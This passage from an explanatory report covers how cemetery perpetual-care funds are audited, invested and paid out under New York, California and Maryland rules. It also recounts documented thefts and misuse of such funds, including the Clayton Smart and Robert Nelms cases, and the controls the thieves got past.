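Fleming may also be biased. *Cemetery Mergers* (Fleming 2021), an article for the state cemetery association's newsletter, lists insufficient investment income among the causes of abandonment but puts most of the blame on New York's "antiquated and burdensome" regulation. His percentages could still be right, and they are lower than California's, where 88 percent of the cemeteries in the study were short. But nobody can check them without knowing what he counted.

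State auditors reported a smaller but better documented figure in the New York State Comptroller's *Monitoring of Not-for-Profit Cemeteries for Fiscal Stability and Adequate Facility Maintenance* (2017). They tested the permanent maintenance funds of 64 cemeteries and found 37 underfunded, by a median of at least $25,500. At a 4 percent yield, that sum would earn $1,020 a year, which would be trivial for Green-Wood but would matter to a rural cemetery that volunteers run on a few thousand dollars.

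These 64 cemeteries were not a random sample. Cuthbertson Law's *Audit Highlights Shortcomings At Division of Cemeteries*, a law firm's summary, describes them as high-risk or abandoned. If so, the 58 percent that the auditors found underfunded should be higher than the statewide share, but it is lower than both of Fleming's figures. Fleming may have used a stricter definition, or older or poorer data. Another possible explanation is that many of the 64 were at risk for reasons other than underfunding, since a New York cemetery can fail because too few people are willing to serve on its board.

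The auditors used two measures that the Division of Cemeteries had developed, and they gave very different estimates of how much money a cemetery needed. The Division replied that its models were only one part of its monitoring, along with annual reports, inspections and direct contact with officials. Its data were too limited for the auditors to run the test on many cemeteries, and it could not routinely analyse the finances of all 1,745 cemeteries it oversaw. New York therefore has no statewide coverage figure comparable to California's 44 percent.

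The New York State Comptroller's auditors also visited 71 cemeteries and thought all of them looked well maintained. The cemeteries could still have been seriously underfunded, since sales may have been paying for the mowing.

Newer state audits do not necessarily measure whether funds cover the cost of care. The Delaware Office of Auditor of Accounts' *Distressed Cemetery Fund Examination FY24* (2026) examines the receipts and payments of a state rescue fund, which receives a share of death certificate fees, for the year to June 2024. It found that the state had not accounted properly for the full fee in some transactions and lacked complete paperwork for several deposits. It did not estimate how much money Delaware's cemeteries will need, which is an important question in a state that had no deposit law in 2017.

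### What California will collect by 2029

The Bureau recommended a follow-up study by the start of 2023. The legislature has since set a later date in AB 3254, which the California Cemetery and Funeral Bureau's *Legislation Update for 2024* (2024) summarises. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 7612.11* requires every licensed cemetery to send the Bureau eleven pieces of information by 1 January 2028, and requires the Bureau to report to the legislature by 1 January 2029.

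Each cemetery must report the year it opened and the year it began collecting care deposits. It must also report its total acreage, how much land it has sold, how much of that land contains spaces with deposits, and how much developed and undeveloped land it has left to sell. Finally, it must report how many spaces it has sold, how many of those have care deposits, and how many are still for sale in developed and undeveloped areas.

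The main improvement is these counts. The 2017 questionnaire asked for them only "if known", so the Bureau sometimes had to assume 1,500 spaces an acre. This time cemeteries must provide them, except for undeveloped land, where they need only report what they know. The Bureau will be able to see how many graves have no deposit for their care, and so how much upkeep the 2017 total may have missed.

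The list omits yearly upkeep costs and fund income. The 2016 questionnaire omitted them too, because the Bureau took them from annual reports, and the law requires it to review the fund levels cemeteries have already reported. The Bureau could combine the two sets of data to compare upkeep costs at full cemeteries with those at cemeteries still selling graves, though the law does not require this. It could then replace the assumed 80 percent with a measured figure.

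## How investment and payout rules affect a fund

The money a care fund provides depends on markets and on what the law lets the trustee pay out. *HB 2088*, a presentation to legislators by the Oregon Division of Financial Regulation, describes the traditional rule that only the fund's net income can pay for care.

Net income normally means interest and dividends. If a share rises from $100 to $160, the $60 gain is not income, even after the trustee sells the share. The Maryland General Assembly's *Cemeteries*, a 2021 act, puts the whole $60 into principal. California requires at least half of the gain to go into principal and lets the trustee put the rest into a reserve for future maintenance and repairs, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Health and Safety Code*. The reserve can never exceed 10 percent of the fund, and a fund whose lifetime losses exceed its lifetime gains can't add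 any gains to the reserve.

### Why trustees buy bonds

Suppose bonds pay 4.5 percent a year and never gain value, while shares pay 1.5 percent in dividends and rise by 6 percent a year. A trustee who puts $1 million into bonds can send the operator $45,000 a year. The same money in shares yields $15,000 in the first year, and the dividends take about 19 years to reach $45,000 a year. An operator who has to pay for mowing now will usually prefer the bonds.

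The actuary Hayden Burrus called the distinction between income and gains "arbitrary, unnecessary and harmful". His 2001 article, *How to Put Aside Enough Now To Cover Cemetery Costs Later*, reappears in *Total Return Method For Perpetual Care Trusts*, a briefing for Maryland legislators. He compared two $100,000 funds, one with 90 percent in bonds and the other with 90 percent in shares. After 20 years, the fund mostly in bonds had grown to $336,185 and the fund mostly in shares to $756,882.

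His example exaggerates the difference because neither fund pays anything out and the share-heavy one grows by more than 10 percent a year, a rate that must have looked more plausible just after the 1990s boom. Burrus still thought the ban on spending the original deposits was sound in most cases.

### What inflation does to a fixed income

The California Cemetery and Funeral Bureau described a $1 million fund that pays out $46,600 a year and doesn't grow. At 2 percent inflation, that payment would buy $38,228 worth of care after ten years and about $25,700 worth after thirty. If the fund covered all of a cemetery's upkeep when the last grave was sold, it would cover 82 percent ten years later and 55 percent after thirty, even without theft or mismanagement.

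Burrus assumed 5 percent inflation, a higher rate than the Bureau's. At that rate, a yearly expense of $1,000 in 2000 would have reached $2,653 by 2020. Consumer prices rose by only about half over those 20 years, or roughly 2 percent a year, so the Bureau's rate fits that period better. But prices then rose 21 percent between 2020 and 2024, so a fixed payment lost almost as much value in those four years as in the Bureau's ten-year example.

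A fund avoids this only if its principal grows as fast as prices after payouts to the operator. With the returns assumed above, the trustee would need to hold about a third of the money in shares to get 2 percent growth. The first year's payout would then be $35,000 instead of $45,000, so the operator would give up more than a fifth of its income now to protect the value of its later income.

### Saving income while graves are still selling

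Operators can also make a fund grow by leaving the income in it. A $100 deposit earning 4.66 percent a year grows to $392 after 30 years if the trustee reinvests all the income, and it then earns $18.27 a year. If the operator spends the income every year, the deposit stays at $100 and earns $4.66 a year. Reinvesting half the income would increase the deposit to about $200 over the same period.

Reinvesting the income for 30 years could have made even California's old minimum deposit enough to cover upkeep. A $117 deposit would have grown to $459 and earned $21.38 a year. The Bureau's upkeep estimate of $11.34 a space per year would have risen to $20.54 by then at 2 percent inflation. If the operator had spent the income each year instead, the deposit would have covered 27 percent of upkeep.

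A real cemetery would do worse, because its last deposits would have no time to grow. If it sold the same number of graves each year for 30 years and deposited $117 for each, the fund would cover a little over half the cost when sales ended. That is still about twice what it would have covered if the operator had spent the income.

An operator that waits 30 years to draw income from the fund has to pay for mowing with other money, a total of $139.80 for each $100 deposited. The larger fund then earns an extra $13.61 a year, so it takes about ten more years to make up for the income given up. An owner who plans to sell the business may never benefit.

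Many operators couldn't afford to put off spending their funds' income. If California's operators had saved all of that income in 2016, they would have had to increase their own spending on upkeep by 54 percent. Cemeteries with weak sales could least afford that, and they are often the ones that will need a larger fund soonest.

The law gives operators little reason to save. California limits the maintenance reserve to 10 percent, only about two years' income at the average yield. An operator that saved more would probably have to add the excess to principal, where it couldn't withdraw the money in an emergency.

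### Paying out a share of the total value

Under a total-return payout, the trustee distributes a fixed percentage of the fund's value each year, whether the fund's returns come from income or gains. If interest and dividends don't cover the payment, the trustee sells investments. Statutes often call such a trust a unitrust.

Under the returns assumed earlier, a $1 million fund with 60 percent in shares and 40 percent in bonds would earn 2.7 percent a year in interest and dividends and 3.6 percent in growth. An income-only rule would pay the operator $27,000 a year. A 4 percent payout would pay $40,000 and still leave the fund growing by 2.3 percent, slightly faster than prices. At 5 percent, growth would drop to 1.3 percent and the fund would slowly lose purchasing power.

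All of this depends on shares continuing to rise. If they rise by 3 percent a year instead of 6, the 4 percent payout leaves the fund growing by only 0.5 percent a year. Its dollar value still rises slightly, but it buys less care every year.

The Maryland briefing lists 15 states with total-return laws for care funds or unitrust provisions. A 2017 Regions Bank article reprinted in the briefing lists 11 of them that changed their rules for cemeteries. Florida, Iowa, Missouri, Oklahoma and Tennessee were the first, and Texas, Virginia, Georgia, Nevada, Colorado and Arizona followed. The other four, Delaware, Indiana, North Carolina and Washington, may have only general trust laws that care funds can use.

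California and Maryland began allowing the method in 2021, and New York has its own version. These three states protect principal in different ways:

| | New York | Maryland | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly payout | All interest and dividends, plus enough principal to reach 4% of the fund's value; more if prudent | Up to 4% of the average value at the last three year-ends | Up to 5% of the fund's value |
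| Conditions | Written investment policy and 60 days' notice to the Cemetery Board | Trustee's statement that principal is safe, and the regulator's approval | Regulator's approval, expertise in managing the fund, and five years of annual reports |
| Protection | The Board can object if the payout exceeds 4% or the policy is missing or inadequate | Payout returns to interest and dividends after a large fall in value | Regulator can order a return to interest and dividends |

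New York's rule, as published by FindLaw, keeps the income rule but also lets a cemetery draw on principal when income falls below 4 percent of the fund. A fund that earns 3 percent can take another 1 percent from principal, and one that earns 5 percent can still pay out all 5. Cemeteries can therefore spend more in lean years without having to save anything in good ones.

### The dispute in Maryland

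Support for Maryland's bill came mainly from the industry. The Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2021) lists a representative of SCI, the large funeral and cemetery company, in favour. The attorney general's consumer protection division and David Zinner, the critic of arbitrary deposit rules, opposed the bill.

The briefing argued that low interest rates had left cemeteries without enough money for upkeep, and that some had passed to towns and states as a result. A percentage payout would also tell an operator in advance how much it could spend. In the reprinted Regions Bank article, the head of the cemetery industry's trade association complained that owners of funds worth millions got only a "thin little income stream".

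An illustration from an SCI subsidiary followed $500,000 from the start of 2003 to the end of 2015:

| | Total paid out | Value at the end of 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced fund paying 4% | $375,536 | $859,733 |
| Balanced fund paying 5% | $441,752 | $757,494 |
| Income-only fund | $371,771 | $671,935 |

The 4 percent fund paid out almost the same amount as the income-only fund and ended up worth 28 percent more. But the comparison starts after three years of falling share prices, which favours funds that hold more shares. The income-only fund also did better than one would expect from the industry's argument. Its value rose 34 percent over the period, slightly more than inflation of about 31 percent.

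Opponents worried that payouts could deplete the principal. Straughn (2021), writing for the consumer protection division in *House Bill 5*, said that nothing would prevent a cemetery from running short and that the regulator might lack the resources or expertise to notice. The Funeral Consumers Alliance of Maryland & Environs argued in *Testimony on HB 5* (2021) that a cemetery could take large payouts while markets were high and be left with a severely depleted fund after they fell. Maryland's 85 licensed cemeteries held about $90 million, so a 4 percent payout would average about $42,000 per cemetery.

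The group also accused SCI of wanting higher profits. A bigger payout does help an operator that is still selling graves, because it replaces money the operator would otherwise spend on upkeep. At a sold-out cemetery, the same payout may be the only way to pay for mowing.

The law as passed addresses some of these objections. If a fund's value is at or below 80 percent of its average over the past three year-ends, plus any new deposits, the trustee must pay only interest and dividends for the rest of the year. In SCI's illustration, the 4 percent fund was worth $573,815 at the end of 2008. Its previous three year-end values averaged about $780,000, so it would have needed more than about $624,000 to avoid the restriction.

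This protects principal by cutting the operator's income during a crash, when sales may be falling too. The regulator can also limit payouts after reviewing five to seven years of results, but this requires expertise that opponents doubted it had. The law requires the regulator to report by December 2027 on how many cemeteries have chosen the method and how their funds have performed.

### Low rates, then higher ones

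Few published figures show what individual care funds paid out between 2020 and 2026. The Cemetery and Funeral Bureau's *Sunset Review Report 2024* (2024) puts the total value of California's care funds at about $2.3 billion. The 180 cemeteries in the earlier study had $1.20 billion, and at the end of 2016 their funds would have needed a yield of 7.8 percent to cover their estimated long-run costs. If costs rose with prices, a $2.3 billion total would have needed a yield of about 5.2 percent in 2023, before counting the upkeep of any graves sold since 2016. The two totals may not cover exactly the same funds.

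Ten-year Treasury notes bought in 2020 paid about 0.9 percent on average, and those bought in 2023 paid about 4 percent. A trustee who put $1 million into these notes in 2020 would receive about $9,000 a year until 2030, while one who waited until 2023 would receive nearly $40,000 a year.

The first trustee could sell the old notes and buy new ones, but by 2023 the old notes would have been worth only about $815,000. Switching would raise the yearly income to about $32,000, but the trust would have to realize the loss. California expects trustees to set aside some income to replace losses of principal, so the operator might not receive all of the increase. A trustee who is judged on preserving principal may prefer to hold the old notes until they mature, leaving the cemetery with the lower income until then.

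Low interest rates probably hurt small cemeteries most, because they have little sales revenue to fall back on. In SCI's illustration, which covers the earlier period of low rates, the income-only fund paid out $34,224 in 2007 and $20,908 in 2012, although it was worth slightly more at the start of 2012 than at the start of 2007.

### Fees on small funds

A trustee who charges 1 percent of a fund's value takes a quarter of the income if the fund yields 4 percent. Maryland doesn't let the trustee deduct fees or taxes from a total-return payout, which protects the operator's budget. But if the fee still comes out of the fund, a 4 percent payout and a 1 percent fee together take 5 percent of the fund each year.

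A 2017 California law limited trustee fees to 0.1 percent of the value of a fund that used the total-return method, according to the Cemetery and Funeral Bureau's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2021). That is $100 a year on a $100,000 fund, and few professional trustees would work for it. In 2019, before the method became available, the legislature replaced the limit with one meant to allow professional management.

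Fixed costs are larger relative to income in small funds. The Assembly Committee on Business and Professions' *Background Paper for The Cemetery and Funeral Bureau* (2024) lists a $500 fee for filing a care fund's annual report, whatever the size of the fund. That equals 15 percent of a year's income for a $100,000 fund earning 3.23 percent, the average return for the 42 cemeteries the Bureau considered weakest, and about 0.2 percent for a $10 million fund with the same return. The cemetery also needs an accountant to sign the audit. Pooling several funds under one trustee, as Texas allows, should spread some of these costs.

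### Spending principal with permission

Some repairs cost more than a fund earns in any one year. Assuming 5 percent annual inflation, Burrus calculated that a $50,000 restoration needed every 20 years would cost $133,000 in 2020 and $934,000 in 2060. California's maintenance reserve is meant for such repairs, but a poor cemetery is unlikely to have filled it.

In New York, a cemetery corporation or the Cemetery Board can ask the state supreme court, a trial court, for permission to use principal from the cemetery's permanent maintenance fund. Whichever applies must notify the other. The judge may allow the money to be used for current maintenance or another purpose, normally as a loan, and decides how the cemetery must repay it. Court supervision distinguishes these loans from the unlawful ones that some operators have arranged for themselves.

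If a cemetery borrows $50,000 from a $200,000 fund that yields 4 percent, the fund's yearly income drops from $8,000 to $6,000 until the cemetery repays the loan. The court can waive repayment only if the cemetery clearly shows that it won't have enough future revenue. A sold-out cemetery can show this more easily than most, but the fund's income would then stay at $6,000 a year permanently.

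## How care funds have been stolen or misused

Most people known to have stolen from a care fund ran the cemetery it belonged to. Some bought a cemetery company to get at its trusts. Others were officers who took money over several years, or board members accused of overpaying themselves and lending trust money to relatives. A few operators sold graves and kept the money they should have deposited in the fund.

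The same owner often controls both a care fund and a pre-need trust, and prosecutors tend to report one total for the two. The largest totals therefore overstate what the care funds lost. Many of these totals are also only allegations, and courts have ordered defendants to repay less than alleged.

### Buying a company for its trusts

A cemetery company can sell for less than the money in the trusts it controls. In August 2004 Clayton Smart, an oil and gas speculator from Oklahoma, agreed to pay about $35 million for 28 cemeteries in Michigan. Parloff's *Stealing from the dead*, published in Fortune, reported that their trusts held $61 million. An honest buyer would pay little extra for that money, because the law reserves it for upkeep and for goods customers have already bought. A buyer willing to steal the money could pay the whole price out of the trusts and have $26 million left, so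 a thief can outbid honest buyers for a well-funded cemetery.

Smart first met the seller, a lawyer named Craig Bush, in September 2003. *The Grave Robbers*, an article in the Detroit business magazine DBusiness, describes Smart as a former bankrupt with no cemetery experience. He borrowed more than $5 million from a Houston lender against a $40 million certificate of deposit that turned out to be forged. According to William Leyton, one of Smart's associates, Deutsche Bank considered financing the purchase but withdrew after checking the buyers' backgrounds. Leyton also testified that Smart was a front for him and another man. Leyton was in federal prison for wire fraud and forgery and had a deal with prosecutors, so his account calls for some caution.

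In early 2004 Bush received a copy of a $100 million government certificate as proof that Smart could pay. No such certificate exists, and Bush's lawyer, Sherry Katz-Crank, recognised it as a forgery. She said she had raised it at a meeting with Smart and the state's cemetery commissioner, who barely reacted. The commissioner approved the sale on 17 August 2004. Bush and Smart signed two days later, and no money changed hands.

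LaSalle Bank held the trusts at the time. According to the attorney general's court filings, Bush had the bank wire $2.4 million from three of them to his own company six days after he signed over the cemeteries. On 31 August Smart asked the bank to send $12 million to his personal account at Smith Barney, Citigroup's brokerage, and Bush received $6.6 million from that account the same day. Smart moved the trusts to Smith Barney. His broker there, Mark Singer, had also been Bush's financial adviser.

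Bush eventually received about $22 million this way, so the trusts paid more than 60 percent of the price of the company that controlled them. Michigan had not charged Bush with a crime when the magazine published its account in 2008. A judge froze the money, and Bush settled after offering to return most of it.

State auditors traced the rest. About $31 million went to Quest Minerals and Exploration, whose oil and gas leases were worth $106,000. Its owner on paper, an aunt of Smart's wife, told the authorities that Smart had her sign the documents. Quest passed much of the money on, some of it to Bush. About $32 million more went into hedge funds, including $25 million to a Nevada firm linked to Carter Green, the man who had vouched for the forged certificate. The remaining $7 million went to a legitimate fund in the Cayman Islands, which the state considered far too risky for a cemetery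 trust.

Within weeks, a banker warned the state that Smart was trying to send the trust money to a personal account. (The magazine dates this to September 2006, but the money had left long before then, so the year must be 2004.) The commissioner wrote back that only accounts in the cemeteries' names could hold the money, and sent Smart a copy. Within days Smart had Singer open 14 new accounts, and the trust money passed through them.

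Citigroup had warnings too, according to *Citigroup Pays $1.5 Million for Supervisory Failures Related to Elaborate Scheme*, a notice from FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator. In September 2004 Singer's previous employer told Citigroup about irregular transfers involving the Michigan trusts. By November Citigroup managers knew that trust money was moving quickly into third parties' accounts. By February 2005 Smart had pledged the trusts' hedge-fund investments as collateral for a $24 million personal credit line, and Citigroup had reason to doubt his account of how he had acquired them. FINRA found that the firm never investigated properly. Citigroup accepted the findings without admitting or denying them.

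In December 2004 Smart used some of the Michigan money to buy Forest Hill, a group of cemeteries and funeral homes in Memphis with about $29 million in trust. Most of this was pre-need money, and about $22 million of it was in insurance policies that guaranteed customers' funerals. Smart cashed in the policies for much less than their face value, which immediately cost the trusts $9 million. Tennessee estimated the total loss at $20 million.

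### How the Smart case came apart

The scheme lasted until Jason Strader, an accountant, went to the Tennessee authorities. He had joined Smart's company in September 2005 to put its accounts in order, and became suspicious when Smart told him to pay another company's vehicle expenses with cemetery money. He left in February 2006 (he was fired, according to the magazine) with hundreds of documents on his laptop. The Tennessee authorities contacted Michigan the same month, according to Leader Publications' *State brings legal action against cemeteries owner* (2006).

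Geraldine Story, a Memphis widow who had prepaid more than thirty years earlier, learned six hours before her husband's wake that his coffin would be painted wood instead of bronze. A better one cost her $3,995. In July 2006 Smart announced that Forest Hill could not honour its 13,465 prepaid contracts unless each customer paid another $4,000, and he blamed inflation.

Michigan's attorney general went to court that December, ten months after the tip from Tennessee. A judge put the 28 cemeteries under a conservator, Mark Zausmer, and made LaSalle Bank the trustee again. Tennessee seized Forest Hill the following month. Zausmer found nearly $5 million in New York funds days before Smart was due to cash it out, so the ten-month delay could easily have cost the trusts more.

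The best-known figure for the Michigan theft is $70 million, about 31 percent of all the cemetery trust money in the state. Michigan Governor's Office's *Granholm Calls for Extradition of Man Charged with Embezzling $70 Million* (2007) reports that prosecutors alleged Smart had converted up to $61 million to his own use and had failed to deposit up to $9 million more from new sales. The $70 million total is an upper limit because the $61 million is everything the trusts held when he bought the cemeteries, including whatever he put into the legitimate fund. The total covers both care funds and money for prepaid merchandise.

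Smart pleaded guilty to all 39 Michigan counts. In September 2011 he was sentenced to four to 20 years, to run alongside five years for federal tax evasion, according to News On 6 (2011). The judge also ordered him to pay the trusts $48.67 million. The state and the cemeteries' new owner had recovered only about $20 million, although the headline of the attorney general's announcement, reprinted in ABC57's *Schuette announces 20-year max sentence, $48 million recovery from cemetery embezzler*, describes the whole sum as a recovery. If the $20 million counts towards the order, the trusts had recovered 41 percent of what he was ordered to pay. If it came on top of the order, the two add up to almost $69 million, close to the original allegation, and the trusts had recovered 29 percent.

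The outcome in Tennessee is harder to establish. The Fraud Talk blog post *Clayton Smart's $70 Million Cemetery Embezzlement Case Wraps Up* (2011) reports that Smart had spent four years in custody there, and that a court ordered him in November 2011 to repay $10 million to Tennessee customers and $30 million to those in Michigan. The Michigan amount doesn't match the state's own figure, so neither of the post's figures is very reliable.

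A Michigan court had already convicted Green for his part in the scheme. Singer's trial in Tennessee ended in a mistrial. Citigroup paid FINRA a $750,000 fine and returned $750,000 in commissions to the trusts, though tens of millions of dollars had passed through its accounts. The cemeteries' buyer, Midwest Memorial Group, sued Citigroup, Smart and the accounting firm Plante & Moran. In *Midwest Memorial Group LLC v. Citigroup Global Markets Inc*, the Michigan Supreme Court refused to hear the accountants' early appeal against a September 2015 ruling, so the litigation was still going on almost nine years after the conservator took over.

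### Robert Nelms in Indiana and Michigan

Four months after Smart bought the Michigan cemeteries, Robert Nelms and his wife bought Memory Gardens, an Indianapolis cemetery company, for $27 million. Singer advised them too. According to *Former cemetery owner avoids prison time* in the Indianapolis Business Journal, prosecutors said the couple drained the company's trusts within days. About $13.7 million of the trust money repaid the loan that Nelms had used for his down payment, so he needed the loan only until he controlled the trusts.

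Prosecutors put the total at about $24 million, though other accounts say $22 million or $27 million. IBJ reported that $4.2 million of the $24 million was perpetual-care money from Chapel Hill Memorial Gardens in Grand Rapids, Michigan. The rest came from Indiana trusts that held money for people who had prepaid, and reports do not separate the care money from the pre-need money.

The theft took at least two years to come out. By 2007 Indiana's Secretary of State was investigating Nelms, according to Justia's summary of a federal appeal, *Katz-Crank v. Haskett* (2016). Early in 2008 the family that had sold him the company asked a court to appoint a receiver, and prosecutors charged him about two weeks later.

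Nelms pleaded guilty to theft and securities fraud in Indiana, where the judge gave him four years of home detention and four of work release instead of prison. In Michigan, he was sentenced to 32 months to 10 years in prison for the Chapel Hill theft, although he had repaid the money, according to IBJ's *Ex-owner of cemeteries gets prison time*. A jury convicted Singer on five counts of theft, and he was sentenced to three years, according to IBJ's *Man gets 3 years in cemetery scheme*. Citigroup agreed to pay Indiana $717,000 for failing to supervise him.

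Prosecutors also charged Katz-Crank, who had represented Bush and then helped Nelms buy cemeteries. Nelms agreed to testify against her, but a jury acquitted her in December 2010, The Indiana Lawyer reported. Her lawsuit against the officials who had pursued her failed, largely because the law shields states and prosecutors from such claims.

Recovery went much better than in Smart's case. The receiver found $5 million, and a court then approved the company's sale to StoneMor, a national cemetery operator, on terms that restored nearly $20 million to the trusts, according to IBJ's *Sale of Memory Gardens restores $20M in trust funds*. Together with the $4.2 million from Chapel Hill, that roughly matches the $24 million prosecutors said was missing. Customers also won a $10 million class settlement, Courthouse News reported, though some of that money may have gone towards restoring the trusts.

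The court's order required any buyer of Memory Gardens to replace at least some of the missing money. StoneMor could presumably afford this because the cemeteries still had graves and funerals to sell. A sold-out cemetery with an empty care fund has almost nothing to offer a buyer, so it probably could not be rescued this way.

### Thefts by owners and officers

Dean Dempsey, who owned Sunnyside Cemetery in Long Beach, California, pleaded guilty to embezzling more than $500,000 from its endowment, which had once held more than $1 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Owner of Cemetery Pleads Guilty in $500,000 Embezzlement*. The case covered his management of the money from 1988 to 1994, when complaints about the state of the grounds led officials to investigate. He faced up to five years in prison.

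When the complaints began, Dempsey said that the endowment earned too little interest to maintain the cemetery. Most of California's care funds also fell short in the state's later study, so a neglected cemetery with a weak fund was not obviously suspicious. At a yield of 4 percent, the missing $500,000 would have earned another $20,000 a year. Smart gave a similar explanation in Memphis.

Ilana Friedman, the second-ranking administrator of United Hebrew Cemetery, a nonprofit on Staten Island, pocketed cash that bereaved families had paid for plots and headstones. Her husband, Arthur, was the cemetery's president. The attorney general put the losses at more than $850,000 between 2005 and 2011, according to The Forward's *Staten Island Jewish Cemetery Boss Admits $1M Looting Scheme*. Ilana Friedman pleaded guilty to grand larceny and received five years' probation. Prosecutors did not charge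 her husband. The couple paid $1.1 million in restitution, and the settlement required the cemetery to strengthen its financial controls and appoint new directors.

The cemetery's outside lawyer, Timothy Griffin, then became acting president. He made six unauthorised wire transfers, totalling $1.9 million, from the cemetery's account to his own escrow account. He needed the money to hide that he had earlier stolen from his legal clients, according to The Forward's *Staten Island Jewish Cemetery Head Pleads Guilty To Embezzling $1.9M*. Griffin pleaded guilty on terms that provided for three to nine years in prison.

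No money is known to have been stolen from United Hebrew's permanent care fund in either case. The Friedmans' theft could have reduced the fund's income, because New York's rule requires at least 10 percent of a plot's price to go into it. If the rule applied to the cemetery and all the stolen cash had been for plots, the fund would have received about $85,000 less.

A case involving a much smaller cemetery came before an Indiana court in March 2026. Trisha Taylor had been board president of the Lutheran Cemetery Foundation in Pershing for eight years, while her husband Dustin was secretary and treasurer. Western Wayne News reported that the cemetery's bank balance fell from $282,266 to $54 during that time, although the cemetery normally cost less than $20,000 a year to run. Police said the couple had written more than $150,000 in cheques to themselves.

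Taylor reached a plea agreement on a reduced theft charge, received a year's probation and had to repay $7,400. Her lawyer said that problems with the evidence would have kept the state from proving the more serious charge, which covered thefts above $50,000. Her husband was due to stand trial in May 2026, and a plea by him could have returned another $6,000. Together, the two sums would be about 9 percent of the value of the cheques. The new board also took over an unpaid mowing bill of $8,015 and could not find some of the plot books and maps that show who is buried where.

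The Pershing money was meant for the cemetery's care, but it was apparently in an ordinary bank account that the two officers could draw on. A trust with an outside trustee would have made it harder for them to write the cheques, though fees take a large share of a fund that small.

### Deposits that never reach the fund

An operator can also steal care money before it reaches the fund. Ruby Nell Morgan, the former owner of a large cemetery in Pascagoula, Mississippi, admitted taking payment for headstones she never delivered. Prosecutors said she had also failed to set aside the required share of her sales for perpetual care (Associated Press, 2014). She pleaded guilty in 2011 and in 2014 received an eight-year suspended sentence with three years' probation.

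Missing deposits are hard to detect from the fund's own records, because a bank statement shows only the money that came in. Somebody has to compare it with the cemetery's sales, and Alabama's sample agreement does not require trustees to do this. Buyers can't easily notice either, because they get their graves whether or not the cemetery makes the deposit.

People who prepay for funerals can usually complain if their money is stolen. In May 2026 a Michigan judge sentenced Terry Kaufman, a former funeral home director, to 85 to 240 months in prison for embezzling money for prepaid funerals and funeral insurance. He pleaded no contest and must repay $1.11 million to 204 people, an average of about $5,400 each, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Former Huron County Funeral Home Director Sentenced for $1 Million Embezzlement Scheme* (2026). Each customer had a contract and a sum to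 claim, and would have needed the money when somebody died. The case did not involve a care fund. Most of a care fund's beneficiaries are dead, and the cemetery can pay for mowing out of sales revenue for years after the principal is gone.

### Pay and loans for a cemetery's board

In September 2019 New York's attorney general sued current and former leaders of Lutheran All Faiths Cemetery in Queens, a nonprofit where more than 540,000 people are buried. The complaint centred on Daniel Austin Sr., who earned $325,000 a year and was president for 24 years before his son succeeded him. It alleged that he took a $900,000 lump sum shortly before he retired in 2014, and that the board had used restricted trust money for mortgage loans to relatives.

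The complaint also accused the board of regularly covering its overspending with money from a protected trust meant for the care of individual plots. *Trump clan final resting place is a mismanaged mess, State AG alleges* (Chung, 2019) reported that the cemetery's own auditor had found in 2017 that the board had drained $1 million from the trust. The complaint alleged that the board ignored auditors' recommendations and appointed treasurers who could not identify basic items on the balance sheet. When the board removed the younger Austin for stealing more than $60,000 of operating money, it let him resign with a full pension and let his father repay the money without interest.

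Families had complained for years about fallen headstones and potholes. Austin Sr. told a local newspaper in 2018 that the cemetery looked that way because families had not paid for upkeep. The retirement payment came to light only through a routine audit by the state's Division of Cemeteries, about five years before the suit.

The case ended in settlements. Austin Sr. agreed to return the $900,000, and another former leader, Anthony Mordente, agreed to return $585,000, according to Legal Newsline's *Attorney General secures $1.6 million from ex-leaders of Queens cemetery* (2024). Four other directors had already admitted improper financial transactions and agreed to repay $187,100. The total, about $1.67 million, is to be spent on restoring and maintaining the cemetery. Both Austins and Mordente are barred from managing money for any New York nonprofit.

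Most of the $1.67 million is pay and benefits that the leaders should not have received. No trial tested the claim that the board had drained $1 million from the trust, and the announcement lists no separate repayment for it. Excessive pay can hurt a care fund even if no one takes the principal directly, because it leaves less operating money for mowing and makes the board more likely to draw on the restricted money.

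### How long the thefts lasted and what came back

The table compares the cases in which both the period and some outcome are known.

| Case | Period before exposure | What exposed it | Money back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart, Michigan | About 18 months | Accountant with company records | About $20 million, against up to $70 million alleged |
| Nelms, Indiana and Michigan | Two to three years | State investigation | Nearly all of about $24 million |
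| Sunnyside, Long Beach | About six years | Complaints about the grounds | Unknown |
| Friedman, United Hebrew | About six years | Unknown | $1.1 million, against losses of more than $850,000 |
| Lutheran All Faiths, Queens | About five years from the retirement payment to the suit | Routine state audit | $1.67 million in settlements |
| Taylor, Pershing | Up to eight years | Unknown | $7,400 ordered, against more than $150,000 in cheques |

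The two purchases came to light fastest, probably because they were so large. Withdrawing $61 million in a few weeks alarms bankers and soon leaves a company unable to pay for coffins. An officer who takes $80,000 a year can go unnoticed for much longer. The period for Smart is also short partly because it ends at the accountant's tip. Several people had seen the warning signs by the end of 2004.

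Recovery depended less on the thief's sentence than on whether someone could pay. Nelms's cemeteries had a buyer, and the Queens leaders had large retirement payments and salaries to return. At Pershing, the state had two former officers to pursue, and a defence lawyer doubted that it could prove most of the loss. These thefts were all discovered, so the average theft probably lasts longer than these did.

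### The controls they got past

Michigan approved Smart as a new owner and let him hire the general manager he had listed, a man whom Tennessee had banned from the funeral business. A private bank had rejected the buyers after a background check. Before a sale, a regulator could also ask where the down payment comes from and how the buyer will repay any money borrowed for it. Nelms would have had difficulty explaining his $13.5 million loan, which was due soon after the closing.

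An independent bank as trustee did not protect the money in Michigan, because the bank sent it where Smart told it to. A banker gave the warning, but that could not bring the money back. Michigan has since taken this power away from owners. Under the Michigan Legislature's *MCL 456.536*, a trustee may release a care fund's principal to the cemetery only on a court order requested by the state's commissioner. The remaining weak point is the owner's choice of investments, which can do as much damage as a withdrawal.

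Smart told a newspaper that the ban on self-dealing did not apply to his loans to Quest because he had resigned from the company months before it received the money. Putting the aunt's name on the paperwork was another way around the ban. A rule that covers only the owner's current positions is easy to avoid. The trusts would also have needed someone independent to ask why an oil company with $106,000 in leases should borrow millions from a cemetery.

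Relatives supervised one another in all three nonprofit cases. The Friedmans were president and second-ranking administrator at United Hebrew, the Taylors were president and treasurer at Pershing, and the Austins served as president one after the other in Queens, where the father later chaired the board. The Pershing judge said other board members should have raised concerns earlier. The auditor in Queens did raise concerns, but to the board that was spending the money.

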